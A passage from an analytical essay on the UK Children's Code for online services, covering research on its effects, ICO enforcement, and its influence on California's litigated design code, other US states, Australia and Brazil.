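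Some respondents thought the ICO was extending data protection into online safety. The draft treated "likes" as a persuasive feature, and critics wanted evidence of actual harm before the ICO restricted such features. The ICO narrowed the standard on nudges to those involving personal data. It conceded that it was no expert on children's wellbeing and said it would rely on official advice, including advice to take precautions. Data protection and online safety remain hard to separate, because a company that uses a child's data to choose her videos is deciding about both data and content.

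### Ages and stages

Livingstone has since criticised the wider group of rules that includes the Code. In *Conceptualizing age-appropriate social media to support children's digital futures*, Livingstone and Sylwander (2025) argue that age-based bans and "age-appropriate" design rules often rest on dated "ages and stages" theories, in which children pass through fixed levels of development at set ages. They prefer the principle of evolving capacity, under which a child's autonomy grows with their understanding.

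This is more convincing as psychology than as guidance for software companies. A company can't judge a 12-year-old's understanding without testing her or monitoring her behaviour, and the monitoring would itself be profiling. Livingstone and Sylwander acknowledge that social science offers policy makers limited guidance they can use directly, and call on developmental psychologists to scrutinise proposed age limits. In the meantime, strong defaults for everyone under 18 avoid some of the problem, because they don't depend on telling a mature 13-year-old from an immature one.

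Livingstone's objection to fixed ages also applies to social media bans, which she thinks can sacrifice children's right to take part in order to protect them. EU Kids Online's *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media*, based on answers from 29,169 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 countries, describes online life as part of friendship, school and leisure. That suggests children would lose something under a ban, but it doesn't show whether the loss would outweigh the benefit.

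### Counting what companies changed

The most detailed evidence on the Code's effects comes from two studies by Steve Wood for the Digital Futures for Children centre, which Livingstone directs and LSE runs with 5Rights. For *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed for children since 2017, and why. Only eight replied, with limited information, so he searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for announcements, added news reports, and sorted each change by type and by the risk it addressed.

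He found 128 changes between 2017 and early 2024, of which 42 came in 2021, the year the Code took full effect. Sixty-three were "by default" changes, which protect children without anyone having to act. In July 2021, for example, Instagram began giving new users under 16, or under 18 in some countries, private accounts by default. Another 37 changes were tools that a child or parent has to use.

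Livingstone was delighted. "No longer need the public wait for businesses to regulate themselves!" she said in LSE's *Social media companies make significant child privacy and safety changes* (2024). She particularly welcomed the defaults, because users don't have to turn them on.

The timing suggests that the Code mattered, especially since 25 of the 2021 changes were defaults. But only five of the announcements Wood examined mentioned any legislation, and none named the Code. Companies were also preparing for other rules. The EU had proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the UK government introduced what became the Online Safety Act in 2021. Wood acknowledges this and treats the link as plausible rather than certain.

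The count is also weak evidence about commercial profiling. Wood put 56 changes under content risks and only 11 under consumer risks, which include commercial profiling. Another 41 were "cross-cutting", a category that includes privacy of all kinds. Some companies did restrict targeted adverts or alter their recommendations. But private Instagram accounts, the standard example of success, mainly protect children from other users rather than from profiling by Instagram.

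Wood's second study, *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (5Rights Foundation, 2026), covers 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots, from 2024 to 2026. It found 108 changes through public announcements, policies and requests to the platforms. Only five platforms answered the requests, and several large ones said they lacked the resources to do so. Among Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat, tools such as parental controls had overtaken defaults as the largest category of change. Wood objects that this hands responsibility back to families, and his first study had already found that few parents use such controls.

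In *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, Posos Devrani (2026) suggests a less worrying explanation for part of the shift, which is that the big four may have already built most of their defaults. Instagram can announce private accounts for teenagers only once, and the setting keeps working without appearing in the next count. Defaults were still the largest category on the other platforms, mostly in the form of age assurance.

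Wood found at least one method of age assurance on 46 of the 70 platforms, most often a facial scan that estimates age. Another 11 relied entirely on asking users how old they were, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). Many platforms cited the Online Safety Act as their reason for checking ages, so the Code is not solely responsible for the checks. The rules cover AI chatbots less clearly. Some chatbots fall outside the Online Safety Act because they are neither search engines nor services where users meet each other, and the ICO has not updated the Code for AI. Wood thinks American lawsuits over child suicides may have prompted some of the chatbot companies' recent changes.

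Neither total measures how well children are protected. Wood counted large and small changes alike, and a company that started with poor settings has more to announce than one that started with good ones. Companies may also make changes without announcing them, or announce a control that hardly anyone uses. Finding out whether the changes work would require access to the companies' data, or independent tests using children's accounts.

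Most of the people behind this research also had a stake in the Code. Wood was Deputy Commissioner at the ICO from 2016 to 2022 and oversaw the Code's development. 5Rights, which campaigned for the Code, funds the centre that published his studies, and the ICO had paid for Livingstone's project on children's data. Two outside professors reviewed the first study, and the second is unflattering to the regulators. But these ties are a reason to give more weight to Wood's records of particular changes than to his judgement that regulation caused them.

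### Fines and new law

In February 2026, the ICO fined MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 over children's data (ICO, *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children's privacy failures*, 2026). Later that month, it fined Reddit £14.47 million (ICO, 2026). Imgur had no age checks and Reddit had none until July 2025, so both used the data of children under 13 without a lawful basis. Both also failed to assess the risks to children in time. Reddit intends to appeal, according to SCL's *ICO fines Reddit £14.47 million for children's privacy failures*.

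The two cases support some of the earlier objections. The ICO justified the Imgur fine partly by the risk that children would see material about eating disorders or violence, which is a safety argument as much as a privacy one. Imgur was also unavailable in Britain at the time of the fine. The Code still allows companies to protect all users instead of checking ages, but the ICO now insists that services with a minimum age enforce that minimum.

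Neither fine was for profiling a teenager by default. The ICO's *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks* (2026) mentions two inquiries closer to Livingstone's concern. In March 2025, the ICO began investigating how TikTok uses children's data to recommend videos, and in December it asked Meta for information about Instagram's recommendations. 5Rights Foundation's *Five years of the Children's Code* cites ICO research in which 76% of children said seeing more of the same kinds of content kept them online longer than they wanted. 5Rights considers enforcement too weak and wants the government to put the Code into primary legislation.

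The ICO prefers to emphasise what it has obtained without fines. By August 2026, it calculated that privacy improvements by platforms since April 2024 had affected nearly five million child users, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026). That figure counts the children reached, so it could be large even if the changes made little difference to each child. Snapchat had promised stricter age checks, and both Snapchat and Instagram had improved their location-sharing features. The ICO was still considering action over age checks at six high-risk services.

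Parliament has moved some of the Code's principles into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, online services that children are likely to use must consider how best to protect and support them, and must take into account that children have different needs at different ages and may be less aware of the risks of data processing. These provisions are now in force, according to the business guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman reports in *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* that the ICO thinks a company that already follows the Code will probably meet the new duty.

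In May 2026, the ICO updated its general guidance on children's data, advising organisations to avoid profiling children "wherever possible". It did not revise the Code itself. A&O Shearman expects revisions later, and Parliament would have to see them first. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which will include guidance on children's data.

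## How other jurisdictions took up the Code

Lawmakers elsewhere could copy the British Code, regulators could write guidance based on the same principles, and companies could extend the protections they had introduced for Britain to children everywhere. 5Rights and former ICO officials say all three have happened. The evidence is strongest for copied laws, because some lawmakers and officials named the Code as a model.

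The evidence of the Code's influence is weakest for companies. In *Lessons from the UK's Design Code*, Denham and Wood (2023) write that many American companies already apply the Code's standards worldwide, but they cite no source. Elizabeth Denham was Information Commissioner when the ICO wrote the Code, and Wood was her deputy. Denham is now a trustee of 5Rights. They credit the Code with limits on how advertisers target under-18s on Facebook and Instagram, and report that an unnamed large technology company told them the Code had affected it more than GDPR enforcement had. But even a worldwide change wouldn't show which country's law prompted it, and no announcement in Wood's first study named the Code.

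### Guidance and General Comment 25

In 2021, Ireland's data protection regulator published its Fundamentals, which tell companies not to profile children for advertising unless they can show that this is in the children's best interests. The Dutch Code for Children's Rights, published the same year, also tells designers to prevent the profiling of children. Neither is a statutory code like Britain's. The Irish document still matters to large companies because it sets out how the regulator interprets the GDPR, and the regulator supervises Meta, Google and TikTok, which have their European headquarters in Dublin. No regulator enforces the Dutch code itself, but it draws on laws that regulators do enforce.

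In the foreword to 5Rights Foundation's *Approaches to children's data protection* (2022), Kidron and Denham call both texts "entirely consistent" with the British Code, but that doesn't show that either drew on it. All three build on the GDPR, and the Council of Europe had urged governments to ban the profiling of children except in their best interests in 2018, before the ICO published its draft. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, seems likelier to have borrowed from the Code in its 2021 guidelines. They allow profiling under the same two conditions as the Code, which are that the company has "a compelling reason" and that it protects children from harmful effects.

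The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted General Comment 25, on how the Convention applies online, in 2021. It is stricter than the Code. The Committee tells governments to prohibit by law the profiling or targeting of children for commercial purposes based on their actual or inferred characteristics, whereas the Code allows profiling if a child validly consents. According to the 5Rights Foundation mapping, the Committee also opposes digital surveillance of children that is routine, indiscriminate or done without their knowledge, and wants businesses to assess their effects on children's rights and publish the results. A general comment is an authoritative interpretation of the Convention, but no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it.

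Livingstone had argued for such a comment in a 2017 report with the children's rights specialists Gerison Lansdown and Amanda Third, and she was one of the experts who helped draft it. The reference to inferred characteristics fits her team's distinction between data given and inferred data. But the Committee consulted governments and many other experts, so the wording should not be credited to her.

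Claims about the Code's influence abroad come mainly from 5Rights and the former commissioners, while the studies from Livingstone's centre count changes by companies rather than foreign laws. On school technology, though, Livingstone held up the Dutch government's dealings with Google as an example for Britain to follow.

### California's Act

California passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously in 2022. In a passage that Denham and Wood quote, the legislators wrote that businesses "may look to guidance and innovation" developed in response to the British Code. Like that Code, the Act covered services "likely to be accessed" by under-18s and required high-privacy default settings. Companies could profile a child by default only if they had safeguards and either had a compelling reason in children's best interests or needed profiling to provide the features with which the child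 was "actively and knowingly engaged". That phrase closely follows Britain's standard on data minimisation. The state could seek up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued in December 2022. It calls the Act a "Speech Code" that would make websites censor lawful material and collect sensitive data to check ages. A federal district court blocked the whole Act in September 2023. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the block on impact assessments but told the district court to reconsider most of the rest. The district court blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, and California appealed. The table shows the position after the Ninth Circuit decided *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) on 12 March.

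| Part of the Act | Position after the ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports assessing risks to children | Still blocked | The state would compel companies to give opinions about content |
| Estimating users' ages | Block lifted | The rule doesn't clearly restrict speech, and companies can protect everyone instead |
| Limits on data use, including default profiling | Still blocked | Key terms are too vague |
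| Ban on manipulative design ("dark patterns") | Still blocked | It relies on one of the same vague terms |
| High-privacy defaults and limits on precise location | Block lifted | NetChoice had not shown that the Act as a whole was probably unconstitutional |

NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in general rather than its application to one company. To win on free speech grounds, it had to show that the unconstitutional uses of the law substantially outweighed the legitimate ones. Its arguments were mostly about companies that publish content. California replied that children might also use Lyft, Venmo or Ticketmaster, where a duty to protect their data may have little to do with speech. The Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice couldn't succeed without evidence about all these services.

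The district court had also assumed that estimating ages would force companies to gather a "trove of sensitive data regarding children". The appeals judges pointed to California's evidence of methods that need no extra data, and to the option of giving every user the protections meant for children. That option, which Livingstone favours for privacy reasons, also made the law easier to defend. The judges did not finally approve the age rule, and the district court must reconsider it.

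The district court had found that the limits on data use probably didn't violate the First Amendment, but the limits still failed because both courts thought companies couldn't tell what was prohibited. Californian family courts decide what is in a child's "best interests" from evidence about that child, whereas a company would have to decide in advance for every child who might use its service. The Act also banned uses of data that are "materially detrimental" to a child's wellbeing, and the judges asked whether this covered lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings.

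The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child reads "best interests" as applying to children as a group as well as individually, which would have helped California. But the United States is the only UN member that has not ratified the Convention, so the phrase doesn't have the same legal background there as in Britain.

Both sides claimed to have won. NetChoice pointed out that five of the six provisions it had contested remained blocked. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, stressed in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) that much of the Act could now take effect. NetChoice's count matters more to anyone mainly worried about commercial profiling, because the five blocked provisions include the rule against profiling children by default. California could still amend the Act to define its terms.

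The ruling took effect on 3 April 2026 (Pozza, Stewart and colleagues, 2026, *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated*). Companies must now estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, set high-privacy defaults and tell children when someone is tracking them. The default-settings rule has an exception that also depends on the "best interests of children", so NetChoice might challenge it too. The case is back in the district court, and NetChoice's timeline lists no ruling after March. The courts have so far decided only which side is likely to win and have yet to rule on whether the Act is constitutional.

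Some of the Act's critics don't oppose limits on data. In a brief to the appeals court, the EFF and three allies, including the Wikimedia Foundation, attacked the age provision but asked the judges not to endanger consumer privacy laws. They argued that companies have "solely economic interests" in the data covered by the Act's privacy provisions, so courts should apply a less demanding test than they apply to restrictions on content. This supports Livingstone's view that governments can limit what companies do with data without first checking everyone's age.

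### Free expression in Britain and America

In November 2023, Denham and Wood answered the first Californian ruling, arguing that codes like Britain's are compatible with free expression. The British Code doesn't require companies to moderate content, and it deals with content only where a company uses a child's data to recommend it. The Human Rights Act 1998 also requires the ICO to respect free expression. When newspapers worried about losing readers and advertising, the ICO issued guidance suggesting that they wouldn't need formal age verification. Nobody challenged the Code in court in its first two full years.

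The lack of a British legal challenge to the Code is weak evidence that a similar law would survive in American courts. In Britain, the state may restrict expression if it has a lawful basis and the restriction is proportionate to an aim such as protecting other people's rights. American courts presume that a law aimed at the content of speech is unconstitutional, and the government must prove that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The First Amendment also limits the state's power to make companies speak. Denham and Wood point out that American companies carry out impact assessments "week in and week out", but assessing their own products voluntarily is different from having to tell the state how their content might harm children.

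Denham and Wood's case is stronger on data. The Californian limits on profiling failed because of their wording. In Britain, they write, the ICO guards against vagueness by relying on established guidance about harm, and it cannot act without objective evidence. They concede that "best interests" may look "nebulous on paper", but think companies can tell a decision made with children in mind from a purely commercial one. That is true in obvious cases, but it is less help to a designer deciding whether a personalised feed does a 15-year-old more good than harm. Under California's law, a wrong guess could bring a penalty for every child affected.

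### Later American codes

Eric Goldman, a law professor who opposes these laws, agrees with their supporters about their origins. His *Challenge to Maryland's "Kid Code" Survives Motion to Dismiss* describes Maryland's 2024 law as a version of California's. British influence on Maryland's law is therefore well supported, though it came through California. Later drafters tried to avoid California's problems, and EPIC notes that the codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina leave out the terms that the appeals court found vague. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* describes the legal position as of June 2026.

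| State | Some differences from California's Act | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Defines "best interests" by listing harms and drops the duty to estimate ages, but keeps impact assessments | In force since October 2024; NetChoice is suing |
| Nebraska | At first covered only companies earning at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data | In force since January 2026; an amendment removing that threshold was due in July |
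| South Carolina | Requires reasonable care in using minors' data and designing features, without impact assessments | In force since 5 February 2026; NetChoice sued four days later but had won no injunction |
| Vermont | Names the harms to avoid, such as compulsive use, and prohibits profiling | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

These laws have fared better than California's, which the courts blocked before it took effect, but no appeals court has approved any of them. Perkins Coie's *NetChoice Challenge of Maryland Kids Code Moves Forward* reports that in November 2025 a judge refused to dismiss NetChoice's case against Maryland, finding that NetChoice had adequately alleged violations of the First and Fourteenth Amendments. The law stays in force while the case continues. MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026) reports that in July the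 judge also let NetChoice argue that Maryland was burdening trade between states. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

Connecticut, Colorado and Montana have imposed a duty of reasonable care towards minors, and Loeb & Loeb list no lawsuits against those laws. Laws written this way may be less open to legal challenge, but companies still have to work out what reasonable care means for a recommendation system.

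### Australia and Brazil

Australia is the clearest case of another country following Britain. In 2023, a government review of the Privacy Act proposed a children's code that would match the scope of the British Code as far as possible. Parliament ordered one in 2024, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) published a draft on 31 March 2026. Consultation on the draft closed on 5 June. OAIC's *Children's Online Privacy Code* gives 10 December 2026 as the deadline for registering the final text, which may take effect later.

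According to Mallesons' *OAIC consults on new Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026), the draft would let companies collect only "strictly necessary" data by default. Other uses would need time-limited consent, from a parent if the child is under 15. Children could also ask companies to destroy their data. This limits collection more tightly than an option to switch off personalised adverts, but it still relies on consent for anything beyond the necessary minimum.

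Companies would also have to assess privacy risks before launching a service that children are likely to use, and publish a register of the assessments, according to The Lawyer Mag's *OAIC publishes Children's Online Privacy Code draft* (2026). Australia can require this more easily than California can because Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment. The draft also applies to games, streaming and educational tools, which Australia's minimum age for social media mostly doesn't cover.

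5Rights Foundation says the British Code has also influenced Brazil, but doesn't explain how. Brazil's 2025 law on children's digital rights resembles the Code in covering services that minors are likely to use, and it bans profiling minors to target commercial adverts at them. But Brazil's national children's rights council had already declared advertising aimed at children abusive in 2014, so the ban also has Brazilian origins.

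### Whether the model fits poorer countries

Britain already had a data protection law and a regulator able to fine large companies when it introduced the Code. A poorer country may have neither, and a foreign platform may withdraw a service rather than redesign it for a small market. Protective settings are usually tied to an account, so they are less useful if a family shares one phone and one login. Age checks may shut out children without identity documents. The LSE team's evidence on what children understand came only from British schools.

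In a 2015 paper, before Britain had a Code, Livingstone, John Carr and Jasmina Byrne estimated that one in three internet users was a child. They also pointed out that growth in internet use was increasingly in the global South, while most of the research came from the North. The Committee later consulted 709 children in 28 countries for General Comment 25. That makes the general principles less parochial, but it doesn't test whether Britain's 15 standards would work in Nairobi or Dhaka.

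The objection applies more to age checks and enforcement than to protection by default. India requires a parent's consent before a company processes the data of anyone under 18, which places a heavy burden on parents who may have less experience online than their children. A default that limits data collection for every user doesn't depend on what the parent knows or whether the child has identity documents, but it needs a regulator that can enforce it. A small country might need to act with its neighbours to have that power.
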